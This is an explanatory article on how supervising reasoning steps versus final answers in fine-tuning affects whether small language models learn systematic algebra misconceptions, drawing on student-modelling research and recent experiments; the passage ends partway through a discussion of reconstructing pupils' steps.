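# How supervising reasoning steps or only final answers affects whether fine-tuned models learn systematic errors

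## What it means to supervise steps or answers, and what a systematic error is

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a large body of general text, then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the responses they want. An example for a mathematics problem can contain a full worked solution or only the answer. The written steps before a final answer are called a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Training is *step-level supervision* if the steps are themselves targets or somebody scores them, and *final-answer supervision* if only the answer is used in these ways.

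Whether training supervises reasoning steps or only final answers affects how many problems a model gets right and which mistakes it learns. Example solutions come from textbooks, pupils and often other language models, and some are wrong. If the wrong solutions share a rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, a model might learn that rule and apply it to new problems. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found that models learned wrong algebra rules from worked steps but not from wrong answers alone. Experiments with other tasks and kinds of training complicate that result, and comparing them requires some definitions.

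### The two losses

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict a given target text, token by token. Call the problem $x$ and the target $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, assigns each token a probability that depends on the problem and on the target's earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole target. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of that product. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the derivation in its plainest form:

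$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A target token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model already assigns it a high probability, and a lot if the model assigns it a low one. The loss doesn't depend on whether the target is correct, so if the target contains a wrong step, training makes that step more likely.

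Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, write the two kinds of target as $[z;a]$ and $[a]$, where $z$ is the trace and $a$ the final answer. Putting each into the formula, with $n$ tokens in the trace, gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steps}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})-\log p_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}=-\log p_\theta(a\mid x)$$

(If the answer has several tokens, its term is also a small sum.) The second loss has no sum over step tokens, so it doesn't favor any route from problem to answer over another. The remaining answer term also changes, because it is no longer conditioned on the trace. The last line of a solution usually makes the answer easy to predict, but without the steps the model has to get from the question to the answer before writing any intermediate results.

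Ali and Hossain compared training on reasoning steps with training on final answers alone, keeping nearly everything else the same. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,030 mathematics problems in Bangla, with steps written by the larger model GPT-5.4. Both conditions used the same problems and computed the loss only on the response. On held-out problems from the same collection, training on steps brought no significant gain for three of the four models. On a separate benchmark, it beat answer-only training for all four, by 20.1 to 28.1 percentage points. The training answers were correct, so these results concern accuracy and don't show what happens with faulty data.

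The average training trace in that data set is about 54 words long, so the steps supply most of the terms in the first loss and the answer only a few. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses this imbalance by splitting each response into a reasoning segment and an answer segment and adding a second training stage to refine the answer.

Developers use both targets in practice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same mix of data. The developers discarded the reasoning in the source data for one version and included it in the loss for the other. Comparing the two would be a poor test of the effect of supervising reasoning, because for the second version the developers also left out every conversation that lacked a reasoning trace and counted only the last reply in the loss.

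### Final-answer supervision has two meanings

In the answer-only fine-tuning above, the model writes no steps. The same name also refers to a second procedure, in which the model writes its own steps and a program checks the result. This is a form of reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, use "outcome-based" for two kinds of training. The first is fine-tuning with only the final answer as the target. In the second, a model writes 96 full solutions to each problem, a filter keeps those that end in the right number, and the model trains on them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a more recent version of outcome-based training. The model writes eight attempts per problem, and the reward depends only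 on the format and whether the final answer is correct. The prompt contains no instructions on how to reason.

If $a^*$ is the reference answer, a reward for correctness alone amounts to maximising

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{z}p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

which is the probability that the model's own reasoning, whatever it happens to be, ends in $a^*$. The trace $z$ is back in the formula, but nobody has specified it. A sound trace and an unsound one earn the same credit if both arrive at $a^*$. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) calls the unsound ones false positives and regards them as the main weakness of final-answer checking. The alternative, in the terms of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), is process supervision, which attaches a reward to each step instead of a single total to the whole attempt.

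Evidence about one procedure may not apply to the other. Answer-only fine-tuning can push a model towards an answer it would never have produced, including a wrong one, because the example contains that answer, whereas a reward can only strengthen solutions that the model already writes sometimes. In the filtering procedure, the surviving traces become fine-tuning targets, token by token, so the model trains on steps that no one has checked. When Uesato and colleagues started from a model with no fine-tuning on human solutions, they chose not to reuse samples from the early rounds, because many contained faulty steps that they did not want the model to imitate.

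A model that fails to learn a rule from answers without reasoning steps may still learn one from rewards based on answers, and vice versa.

### Slips, bugs and mal-rules

A *systematic error* comes from consistently applying a faulty method or rule. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call a child's errors systematic if some procedure exists that produces the child's wrong answers. Attributing that procedure to the child then means predicting both which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, uses the term slips for careless, unsystematic errors, which experts make as well as learners, such as when someone who knows how to subtract writes 7 − 3 = 5.

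Psychologists had been cataloguing arithmetic errors since at least the 1920s. According to VanLehn, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton added a precise notation in 1978. They took a formal description of the correct procedure and made one or more small changes to it, such as deleting a rule. The altered procedure reproduced a pupil's answers digit for digit, provided the pupil made no slips. They called the changes bugs, after faults in computer programs.

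*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), an earlier report from the same project, describes a pupil whose teacher thought his errors were random for much of the school year. Whenever a column added up to a two-digit number, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. For a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191: 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1; 7 + 2 is 9; 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1 again; and 2 + 1 is 3. He had done the sum on scratch paper, so the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic.

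Brown and Burton's program BUGGY let teachers practise this kind of diagnosis. It simulated a pupil with a hidden bug, and the teachers set it problems until they thought they could predict its answers. One team, shown 17 + 5 = 13, decided that the pupil was adding the carry digit to the units digit within the column (7 + 5 is 12, and 1 + 2 is 3). They tried a few similar problems and declared that they had found the bug. But their rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, and the program answered 15. Later it answered 21 for 51 + 1707. Adding up every digit in the problem gives all three of the program's answers. The team's test problems had been too similar to the first one to distinguish the two rules.

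The algebra branch of this research uses the term *mal-rule*. Sleeman's *Mis-generalization*, a study of 14- and 15-year-olds, defines a manipulative mal-rule as a correct rule with one stage omitted or replaced by an inappropriate operation. In one example, a pupil turns 4x = 6 into x = 6, and seems to know that it is time to divide but leaves the division out. Liu and colleagues build their own list on a 1990 study of algebra mal-rules by Stephen Payne and Helen Squibb, and also take from it that the frequencies are very uneven, even within a single school. In what follows, *misconception* and *mal-rule* both mean a systematic error that can be written as a faulty version of one correct step.

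Correct examples can also cause a bug. VanLehn describes pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column when subtracting. The textbooks in the study introduced borrowing with only two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the next column to the left. VanLehn hypothesises that the pupils generalised the wrong rule from examples that fit both.

Real pupils are also less consistent than the definition suggests. Researchers had found 76 different subtraction bugs by the early 1980s, but VanLehn reports that bugs can appear, disappear or be replaced by other bugs, sometimes in the middle of a test. *Toward a Stable Diagnostic Representation of Students' Errors in Algebra* found that a relatively large number of algebra bugs were unstable and that the stable ones tended to be rare. A training set in which a program applies one mal-rule without exception is therefore much more consistent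 than real pupils' work.

### One equation, three ways to go wrong

Take 5x = 2(4x + 3). The table shows the correct solution and three misconceptions.

| What the solver does | After expanding the bracket | After collecting x | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correctly | 5x = 8x + 6 | −3x = 6 | x = −2 |
| Multiplies only the first term by 2 | 5x = 8x + 3 | −3x = 3 | x = −1 |
| Multiplies only the second term by 2 | 5x = 4x + 6 | x = 6 | x = 6 |
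| Divides only one side at the end | 5x = 8x + 6 | −3x = 6 | x = 6 |

Liu and colleagues number these misconceptions M2, M8 and M20. Each one changes a single step, and the steps after it are ordinary algebra. (*LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, an earlier paper by the same group (Sonkar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), assigns M8 to the first-term error in its text, but the tables in both papers assign it to the second-term error.)

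Of these three errors, only the first-term error gives −1. Two unrelated misconceptions give 6, so a tutor who saw only that answer could not tell whether to explain brackets or division. The first line of the steps shows which misconception led to the answer.

A second equation could also distinguish the two errors. For the general form $ax=b(cx+d)$, multiplying only the second term leads to $x=bd/(a-c)$, while dividing only one side leads to $x=bd$. When $bd$ is not zero, these agree only if $a-c=1$, as it does here. If the 5 were a 7, the second-term error would give 2, while the division error would still give 6. Liu and colleagues explain the failure of answer-only training by saying that a wrong final answer does not show where the misconception enters the solution. That is true of a single answer, but the answers to hundreds of varied equations together contain enough information to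 separate these rules. If a model still fails to learn from them, the likelier obstacle is that the rule is hard to find.

Steps are also limited as evidence, because how much they reveal depends on how finely the writer has divided the work. Sleeman watched a pupil go from 6x = 3x + 12 straight to 2x = 9 and asked how. The pupil said only that it was all done in one step. Sleeman concluded that the pupil had misread the notation, treating 6x as 6 + x, but noted that someone else might interpret the error as replacing one operation with another.

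### Steps and answers can be wrong separately

A trace is valid if every written step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whatever the final answer turns out to be. That leaves four combinations:

- Valid steps and a correct answer, as in the first row of the table.
- Valid steps and a wrong answer. The division error is an example if the trace stops at −3x = 6 and the answer comes next, because both written lines are true and the fault lies in the final move.
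- Invalid steps and a wrong answer. In the second-term error the line 5x = 4x + 6 is wrong, and x = 6 follows from it impeccably. This is a *propagating error*, one that later steps build on. A mistake that later steps do not use is a *local error*.
- Invalid steps and a correct answer. Two misconceptions can cancel. Given 4x = 2(x + 3), a solver who multiplies only the first term writes 4x = 2x + 3, then 2x = 3. Dividing only one side gives x = 3, which is right.

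The boundaries depend on convention. Uesato and colleagues count the final answer as the last step, so the second combination cannot occur under their definition. Their annotators also marked the first major mistake in a solution and labelled everything after it incorrect, so the labels from that point on are the same whether the error propagates or stays local.

A filter on final answers removes solutions with wrong answers and keeps those with correct answers, even when their reasoning is invalid. In a human check of model solutions, Ali and Hossain found that 15.4% of correct answers rested on invalid reasoning. Uesato and colleagues separately report the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step, because checking the answer will not catch these errors.

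A model's answers to new problems show whether it has adopted a misconception. The usual measure is *misconception accuracy*, the share of applicable problems on which the model gives the answer the misconception predicts. A model that only gets worse at algebra will score low, because its wrong answers will be scattered. The question is which training signals raise this score by leading a model to adopt the rule behind the errors it has seen.

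## Experiments that teach a model a known algebra misconception

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models to make particular algebra mistakes reliably. Such a model could stand in for a pupil while a trainee teacher practises, or help a tutoring program recognise the rule behind a pupil's wrong answer. Prompting a model to play a mistaken pupil is easier but works badly. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) prompted seven models this way and found that they switched to the correct answer almost as often after feedback about a different misconception as after feedback about the one they were assigned. Fine-tuning reduced the problem.

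### Wrong solutions made to order

To get enough wrong solutions, Liu and colleagues wrote a program called MalAlgoLib, which generates linear equations in one unknown and solves them one line at a time. It sorts the equations into 16 types, from $Ax=B$ up to forms such as $Ax=B+C(Dx+E)$. The types form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. Each link is an algebraic operation that turns an equation into a simpler type, and every path ends at $Ax=B$.

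For example, the equation 5x = 2(4x + 3) has the type $Ax=B(Cx+D)$. Expanding the bracket correctly gives 5x = 8x + 6, which has the type $Ax=Bx+C$. A misconception is an alternative link out of the original equation's node. If the solver multiplies only the second term, the link leads to the same simpler type but with the wrong coefficient of x, 5x = 4x + 6. The program then solves this equation correctly, giving x = 6.

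Sonkar and colleagues published pseudocode for MalAlgoPy, the 2024 predecessor of this library. At each step, the program works out the correct next line, checks whether the chosen misconception applies, and substitutes the faulty line if it does. All later lines build on the faulty one, so the errors propagate by design, and the traces contain no slips.

Some misconceptions apply much more widely than others. Multiplying only one term requires a bracket with an x in it, which two of the types have. Four misconceptions corrupt the last step, from $Ax=B$ to x, and every solution passes through that step. Given 5x = 30, they produce 35 (adding the two numbers), 30 (dividing only one side), −25 (subtracting) and 1/6 (dividing the wrong way round). (Both papers count 20 misconceptions and 16 types of equation, but their tables list 19 misconceptions, and the 2024 list of types has 15 entries.)

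### What counts as having learned a misconception

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B, which have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues first trained each model on 2,000 correct examples of every equation type, so that it solved at least 90% of test equations. They then introduced wrong solutions in two kinds of experiment.

A *student model* trains on one misconception, using 100 to 3,200 examples. It should apply the misconception wherever it fits and solve all other equations correctly. A *tutor model* trains on ten misconceptions together. It should be able to reproduce each of them and, when asked, solve every type of equation correctly.

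Call the set of all equation types $P$, and the subset to which a given misconception applies $S$. For each type $T$, let $m_T$ be the share of test equations on which the model gives the answer that the misconception predicts, and $c_T$ the share that it solves correctly. The main measures are averages of these:

$$\text{misconception accuracy}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{T\in S}m_T$$

$$\text{correct accuracy on unaffected types}=\frac{1}{|P|-|S|}\sum_{T\in P,\;T\notin S}c_T$$

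$$\text{overall correct accuracy}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{T\in P}c_T$$

There are 500 test equations of each type. To pass, a student model must score at least 90% on the first two measures, and a tutor model must score at least 90% on misconception accuracy for each of its ten misconceptions and on overall correct accuracy.

These averages give every equation type the same weight, regardless of difficulty. The second measure can't be calculated for the four misconceptions that apply to every type, because it averages over unaffected types. A perfect student model for one of these four misconceptions would get nearly every equation wrong.

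### One misconception, taught through its steps

When the examples included worked steps, the models learned most of the misconceptions. As the number of examples grew, misconception accuracy often barely moved at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. Sonkar and colleagues, who had run the same design on Llama alone, found that 400 to 800 examples were enough for many misconceptions, while correct solving had taken 2,000 per type. That comparison makes misconceptions look easier to learn than they are, because each one changes a single step in a procedure the model has already mastered.

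The number of examples needed varied widely, as these results from Sonkar and colleagues show:

| Faulty rule | Example | Misconception accuracy | Overall correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides only one side at the end | 5x = 30 becomes x = 30 | 94.5% after 100 examples | 24.5% after 800 |
| Adds the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it | 4(x + 3) becomes 4 + (x + 3) | 0.8% after 100, 89.7% after 800 | 54.0%, falling to 23.2% |
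| Swaps addition and subtraction | 7 + 2 becomes 7 − 2 | 1.0% after 100, 98.1% after 3,200 | 63.7%, falling to 18.8% |
| Multiplies the outside number into both factors of a product | 2(3 × 5) becomes 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 | 9.4% after 3,200 | 79.5%, falling to 18.8% |

One other rule was about as hard to teach as the last one in the table. It multiplies each term in a bracket by the outside number but also keeps that number outside, so 2(x + 3) becomes 2(2x + 6). Both rules use the same multiplier twice. Sonkar and colleagues don't explain why these two were hard to teach.

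In all three models that Liu and colleagues trained, correct accuracy fell as misconception accuracy rose. Some of that fall is expected, since a model that applies a bracket error must get the affected bracket equations wrong. Unexpectedly, correct accuracy also fell on problem types that the misconception does not affect. For the misconception of adding instead of multiplying, Sonkar and colleagues report that correct accuracy on those types dropped from 64.1% after 100 examples to 19.8% after 3,200. Liu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overgeneralisation, in which the model applies the misconception to problems where it does not belong.

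Prolonged training on wrong solutions to a few types of equation may also damage what the model knew about other types. In the last two rows of the table, Llama learned to swap addition and subtraction almost perfectly but barely learned the double multiplication, yet its overall correct accuracy ended at 18.8% in both cases. A rule that the model barely learned can hardly have spread to other problems.

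The wrong answers on unaffected types could help separate these explanations. An equation like 3x + 5x = 16 has no bracket, so a bracket error cannot apply to it as written. If the misconception had spread, the model's errors should follow a looser version of it, such as adding wherever it should multiply. If the model had lost the correct procedure, its errors should be more scattered. Neither paper reports this breakdown.

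Liu and colleagues found that, for most misconceptions, adding correct examples to the training data largely restored accuracy on unaffected problem types. They took the smallest number of misconception examples that had produced 90% misconception accuracy and added 0.25, 0.5 or 1 correct example per wrong one. On average, Llama recovered with only 200 to 400 correct examples, and its misconception accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%. In the 2024 experiments, a ratio of 0.25 was often enough. In the same experiments, 200 correct examples raised overall correct accuracy from 26.4% to 88.3% for the rule that moves terms across the equals sign without changing their signs. These results don't show what caused the damage, because correct examples could either teach the model where the faulty rule stops applying or restore a procedure that it had lost.

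Another of the 2024 results raises a question about scoring. For the rule that adds instead of multiplying, Sonkar and colleagues report overall correct accuracy of 90.8% alongside misconception accuracy above 90%. But this rule applies to four of the 15 types they list. If the model gives the misconception's answer on 90% of the equations of those four types, it can be right on at most 10% of them, barring coincidences. Even with a perfect score on the other 11 types, overall correct accuracy could not exceed

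$$\frac{11\times 100\%+4\times 10\%}{15}=76\%$$

Either the researchers asked for correct solutions in a separate prompt, or the 90.8% covers only the unaffected types. Neither paper prints its prompts, so when a student model gives fewer correct answers, it is hard to know whether the prompt asked for them.

### Ten misconceptions at once

The tutor model trained on ten misconceptions: five errors in expanding brackets or collecting terms, the rule of adding instead of multiplying, and all four errors in the last step. Misconception accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples of each increased from 100 to 800. Overall correct accuracy also rose, from 93% to 98%, even though the training data included no correct examples.

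With smaller data sets of 5 to 80 examples per misconception, correct accuracy held steady, but even at 80 examples only one of the ten misconceptions passed 90%. A class of 20 to 30 pupils can't supply enough data, and some misconceptions are rare, so Liu and colleagues suggest pooling pupils' work from several institutions.

Training on ten misconceptions does less damage than training on one. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that seeing many kinds of error helps the model tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Another possible explanation is that the prompts indicate which answer to give. The four last-step errors all apply to 5x = 30, so the same equation can have four different wrong answers as training targets, and the researchers may also want the right answer at test time. A model can produce each of these answers when it is wanted only if the prompt indicates which one to give, so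 the prompts presumably identify the misconception in some way.

If so, the tutor model has to use that part of the prompt to lower its loss. A student model sees the same misconception in every example and can ignore any such label. The tutor model would then learn to use ten faulty procedures on request, while the student model would make its one error by default. The tutor model's examples also cover every type of equation, whereas a student model for a bracket error may see only two types. Training separate models on two misconceptions, three and so on, with the prompts and the range of equations held fixed, would help show how much the contrast between misconceptions contributes.

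Student models better represent what happens when wrong solutions accidentally get into an ordinary training set, because those solutions have no label naming the error.

### The same training without the steps

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiments without the intermediate steps, so that the only target was the wrong final answer. This *answer-only ablation* (an ablation removes one ingredient to see how much it matters) used up to 1,600 examples for the student model and up to 800 per misconception for the tutor model.

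When the training examples did not include steps, misconception accuracy stayed below 30% in all three models. In the student model, it stayed at roughly 15% to 25% regardless of the number of examples. Accuracy was below 1% for three misconceptions. The tutor model's overall correct accuracy fell as training went on, whereas it had risen when the examples included steps.

One of the three rules with misconception accuracy below 1% multiplies only one of the two terms in a bracket. With steps, its accuracy was between 90.2% and 94.5% in the runs that mixed in correct examples. Another of the three turns 2(x + 3) into 2(2x + 6). It is a poor example of the difference that steps make, because Llama had struggled to learn it even from steps.

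According to Liu and colleagues, a model trained on reasoning steps can tie the error to one operation, whereas a model trained only on wrong answers spreads it across the whole procedure.

The fine-tuning loss gives this explanation some support. Suppose the training trace for 5x = 2(4x + 3) contains the line 5x = 4x + 6 and then x = 6. After thousands of correct examples, the model predicts 8x where the trace has 4x, so that token adds a lot to the loss. The next line adds very little, because the model would already write x = 6 after 5x = 4x + 6. Nearly all of the training signal therefore comes from the faulty expansion. If the target is just 6, the loss is high because the model predicts −2, and many different changes would reduce it, including skipping a division or memorising the equation.

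Hundreds of varied equations would rule out most of those changes. But a small model may not be able to learn the rule from them, or to apply it without writing out the steps.

### Solving an equation in one go

To answer $ax=b(cx+d)$ without showing any steps, a model has to compute $bd/(a-bc)$ before it writes its first token. That takes two multiplications, a subtraction and a division. A solver who multiplies only the second term in the brackets by $b$ gets $bd/(a-c)$ instead, which takes one fewer multiplication but is still a lot to compute without intermediate results. A model could therefore have learned this misconception and still fail to answer $bd/(a-c)$, because it can't do the arithmetic without writing out the steps.

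The paper doesn't report the obvious control, which is to train the same models on *correct* final answers alone. If the models reached 90% accuracy that way, a lack of space to write out steps could not explain why they failed on the misconceptions, and the case for Liu and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger. If they reached only 20%, the ablation would mostly show that models of this size need written work to solve these equations, whether the rule is right or wrong.

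The nearest substitute is Ali and Hossain's Bangla experiment, in which all the target answers were correct. On problems like those in training, three of the four models did not gain significantly from steps, so small models don't always need written work. But those three reached only 47% to 49% accuracy with answer-only training. The weakest model scored 29.6% without steps and 18.6 points more with them. On a separate benchmark, answer-only training left three of the four models less accurate than before any fine-tuning, so it can evidently reduce accuracy even when every training answer is correct.

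The format of the targets also seems to have changed partway through the answer-only runs. Liu and colleagues describe the ablation as removing steps from the misconception data, which suggests that the first stage of training still used full worked solutions. If so, each model had seen about 32,000 correct solutions written out line by line, and then received at most 1,600 examples (for the student model) that gave only a number after the equation. On a test equation, the model might have gone back to writing steps, in which case it would probably have used the correct procedure it had learned with them and scored close to zero on the misconception. Or it might have given only an answer and got the arithmetic wrong. Both would lower misconception accuracy, but only the second would also lower correct accuracy.

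The tutor model's correct accuracy fell, which suggests that answering without first writing steps was at least part of the problem. This isn't conclusive, because all the answers in that training set were wrong and also lacked steps. For the student model, the paper reports only misconception accuracy in the answer-only condition. Sample outputs would show whether the models were still writing steps.

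Misconceptions about the last step offer a cleaner test. A pupil who divides only one side of 5x = 30 gets x = 30, and that single line is the full solution. A bare answer therefore hides no step in which the model would have to locate the error, and the model needs hardly any arithmetic because it only has to copy a number. Llama reached 94.5% on this misconception after 100 examples that included steps. If a model can't learn it from bare answers even on equations like 5x = 30, neither missing steps nor lack of working space is a good explanation, and the change of format becomes the leading explanation.

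Liu and colleagues don't break the answer-only results down by type of equation, so their average could hide a success. This misconception applies to all 16 types, which count equally in the average. A model that applied it perfectly to the four easiest types and never to the other 12 would score 25%, the top of the range they report for the student model. That pattern would mean the model can learn a misconception from answers when the calculation is short, which a score of 25% on every type would not show.

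Scoring could also account for some of the gap. The answers 6/5 and 1.2 fit a misconception equally well, but a program that compares them as text will count one as a miss. A model that answers without working may well use a different form from one that has just written out a fraction. Liu and colleagues don't state their rule for matching answers. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) puts algebraic expressions into a standard form before comparing them and allows a small tolerance for decimals. Scoring could easily move an average by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from over 90% to under 1%.

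### How much a wrong answer gives away

MalruleLib also tests more directly whether a wrong answer reveals the rule behind it. Chen and colleagues turned 101 documented misconceptions, from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra, into small programs. They showed a model one problem with a student's wrong answer and asked it to predict the same student's answer to a new problem. In some trials the model also saw the student's steps. The model received no training, so it had to work out the rule from the single example in its prompt.

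The new problem sometimes used the same template as the example (the same form with different numbers) and sometimes a different one. For instance, a student who believes that $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}=a+b$ might evaluate a formula in the example, then find the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north in the new problem. The model's prediction counts as correct only if it matches the student's answer, 11.

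Across nine models, predictions based on a wrong answer alone were correct in 56.1% of cases with the same template and 40.5% with a different one. Adding the steps raised these figures to 64.6% and 46.5%. Although steps help, a single wrong answer often identifies the rule well enough to predict the next error. This doesn't fit well with the idea that answers fail because they don't show where the mistake lies.

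The results are more mixed for the three model families that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned. The table gives the share of correct predictions. For the last column, Chen and colleagues described the misconception to the model in words instead of giving it an example.

| Model | Same template, answer only | Same template, with steps | Different template, answer only | Different template, with steps | Rule described in words |
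|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 43.6% | 17.7% | 29.4% | 6.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.7% | 42.5% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 55.7% | 39.1% | 34.6% | 17.4% |

Llama and Phi did much better when they saw the steps, which supports Liu and colleagues. Qwen did slightly worse with steps and could infer the rule from the answer in most of the same-template cases. Yet when fine-tuned without steps, Qwen failed just as the other two did. The wrong answers therefore probably contained enough information, at least for Qwen.

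The last column fits less well with the idea that locating the error is the main obstacle. A description such as "students distribute the square root over addition" states the error exactly, yet all three models did worse with descriptions than with any kind of example. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because turning a verbal description into a definite sequence of operations is hard, and because instruction tuning has trained models to correct misconceptions instead of reproducing them. Under either explanation, a model can be told the rule and still fail to apply it. Worked steps in training data show how to apply the rule as well as where the error occurs.

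These tests are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and uses hundreds of examples instead of one. Researchers could test the explanation directly by fine-tuning a model with the wrong final answer as the only target, but adding a note to each prompt identifying the operation that goes wrong. If the model lacks information about where the error occurs, misconception accuracy should rise sharply. If accuracy stays near 20%, the model needs the written work for some other reason.

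### "Regardless of data size"

Liu and colleagues conclude that without steps neither kind of model acquires misconceptions "regardless of training data size". The sizes they tested don't justify such a broad claim. The largest answer-only run for a student model had 1,600 examples, half the maximum with steps. In the 2024 experiments, the swap of addition and subtraction, trained with steps, went from 1% at 100 examples to 98% at 3,200. If answer-only learning also follows an S-shaped curve but needs more examples, the flat results up to 1,600 could be the start of that curve. Learning theory gives some reason to expect this, since for certain problems the number of examples needed grows much faster when the steps are missing.

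The amount of training was also modest. If the 1,600 examples are a total and not a number per equation type, which the paper doesn't make clear, three passes through them in batches of 16 would update the model's weights 300 times. With the same settings, the first stage, which had 2,000 correct examples of each of 16 types, would take about 6,000 updates. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate and number of passes for all their experiments, so the settings may have suited worked solutions better than bare answers.

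Even so, the difference remains when the training sets are the same size. With 800 examples, many misconceptions were at or near 90% when the models were trained on the steps, and none came close when they were trained only on answers. This is a strong reason to expect that fine-tuning a small model on a few hundred or a few thousand wrong solutions will pass on a misconception much more readily if the solutions include worked steps, at least if the model has already learned to solve the problems step by step.

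The reason for the failure matters most to people who want to build models of real pupils. School assessments usually record only final answers, so Liu and colleagues suggest collecting pupils' written steps. They propose using secure data enclaves, where researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking them away, or federated learning, which trains a model without pooling the records. Both require new infrastructure. If final answers often contain enough information to identify the rule, and models mainly lack an example of how to carry it out, researchers could instead infer plausible steps from existing answers and train on those.

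## Reconstructing the steps behind students' wrong answers

Reconstructing pupils' missing steps would let researchers train models on existing school records. A multiple-choice test stores only the option a pupil chose, and Chen and colleagues report that even ASSISTments, a large online homework platform, doesn't capture pupils' solutions. The answer-only ablation by Liu and colleagues suggests that models need worked steps to learn a misconception. If so, a language model would have to infer the steps pupils might have taken.

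Reconstructed steps can't add information about the student, because the model derives them from the problem, the answer and general patterns of human error. They might still help by showing how to carry out a faulty rule, but they can also mislead if they show a rule the student didn't use.

### How much the true steps help

MalruleLib gives a rough upper limit on how much reconstructed steps could help when a model sees them in its prompt, because its programs generate a pupil's steps and answer together, which makes the steps exactly right. Seeing these steps improved models' predictions of the pupil's next error on a different kind of problem by 6 points on average, but the gain varied widely. Llama-3.3-70B, which inferred little from the answer alone, rose from 34.6% to 48.5%. The three models that did best without steps gained only 3 to 4 points each. These three have little need for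 reconstructed steps, but they could write them for a weaker model to train on.

Chen and colleagues propose that kind of training but don't test it. Steps in a prompt can have a different effect from steps in training data. For example, Qwen3-4B was slightly worse at predicting errors when the prompt included the steps, but it learned most misconceptions when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on steps.

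### Running a misconception forwards

Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, developed a method called MISTAKE that generates wrong answers, misconceptions and faulty reasoning together. It uses school mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi, and every part of it runs on Llama-3.1-8B:

1. The model reads a question and its correct answer and proposes three wrong answers. The four answers form a multiple-choice question.
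2. For each wrong answer, a misconception-inference model reasons about what might have led a pupil to it and describes the misconception in one sentence.
3. A student-simulation model receives the question and that sentence, but not the wrong answer they came from. It writes out the reasoning of a pupil with the misconception and chooses an option.
4. A program compares the two answers. If they match, the example counts double in training. If the simulated pupil has chosen the correct answer, the example counts for nothing. Any other wrong answer gets the normal weight.
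5. Ross and Andreas fine-tune two fresh copies of Llama on the results. One learns to go from a misconception to reasoning and an answer, the other from an answer to reasoning and a misconception. The new models then generate the next round of data, for four rounds in all.

For example, the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27. Given the wrong answer 17, the model might infer that the pupil takes the range to be the largest number. A simulated pupil with that belief also answers 17, so the example counts double. Given the wrong answer 2, the model might infer only that the pupil doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. That is too vague to reproduce the answer 2, since the simulated pupil might subtract the last number from the first and get 12.

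This training data contains no human examples of errors, although the prompts include a few that the researchers wrote by hand. An explanation can pass the comparison in step 4 by chance, because the simulated pupil chooses from a short list. Even with a useless explanation, a random choice among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Ross and Andreas tested the trained models on wrong options that teachers had written and labelled with misconceptions. Given a misconception, the simulation model chose the matching option 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8% before training. GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% with prompting alone. In the reverse task, the model described the misconception behind a wrong option, and the researchers ranked the data set's misconceptions by their similarity to that description. The score was 1 if the correct misconception ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second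 and so on, and 0 if it ranked below 25th. Training raised the average score from 0.178 to 0.204, compared with 0.271 for GPT-4.1.

Some of the trained model's explanations could not have produced the wrong answer. In one example, the wrong answer to 50.09 − 0.1 is 50.99. The model attributed this to adding instead of subtracting, but that would give 50.19. The teachers labelled the error as borrowing without reducing the next digit, which does give 50.99.

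The ablations show that the comparison in step 4 helps and that training both models works better than training one. But both models write reasoning in every condition, so the gains could come from the pairs of misconceptions and answers alone. Retraining the simulation model on the same examples with the reasoning deleted would show whether they do.

### Several routes to the same answer

In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for several explanations of each wrong answer in 2,220 faulty solutions to word problems from MathDial, a collection of tutoring examples. For each answer, Claude Sonnet 4 played a confident seventh-grade pupil and wrote 12 short solutions, each of which had to reach that answer through a single mistake.

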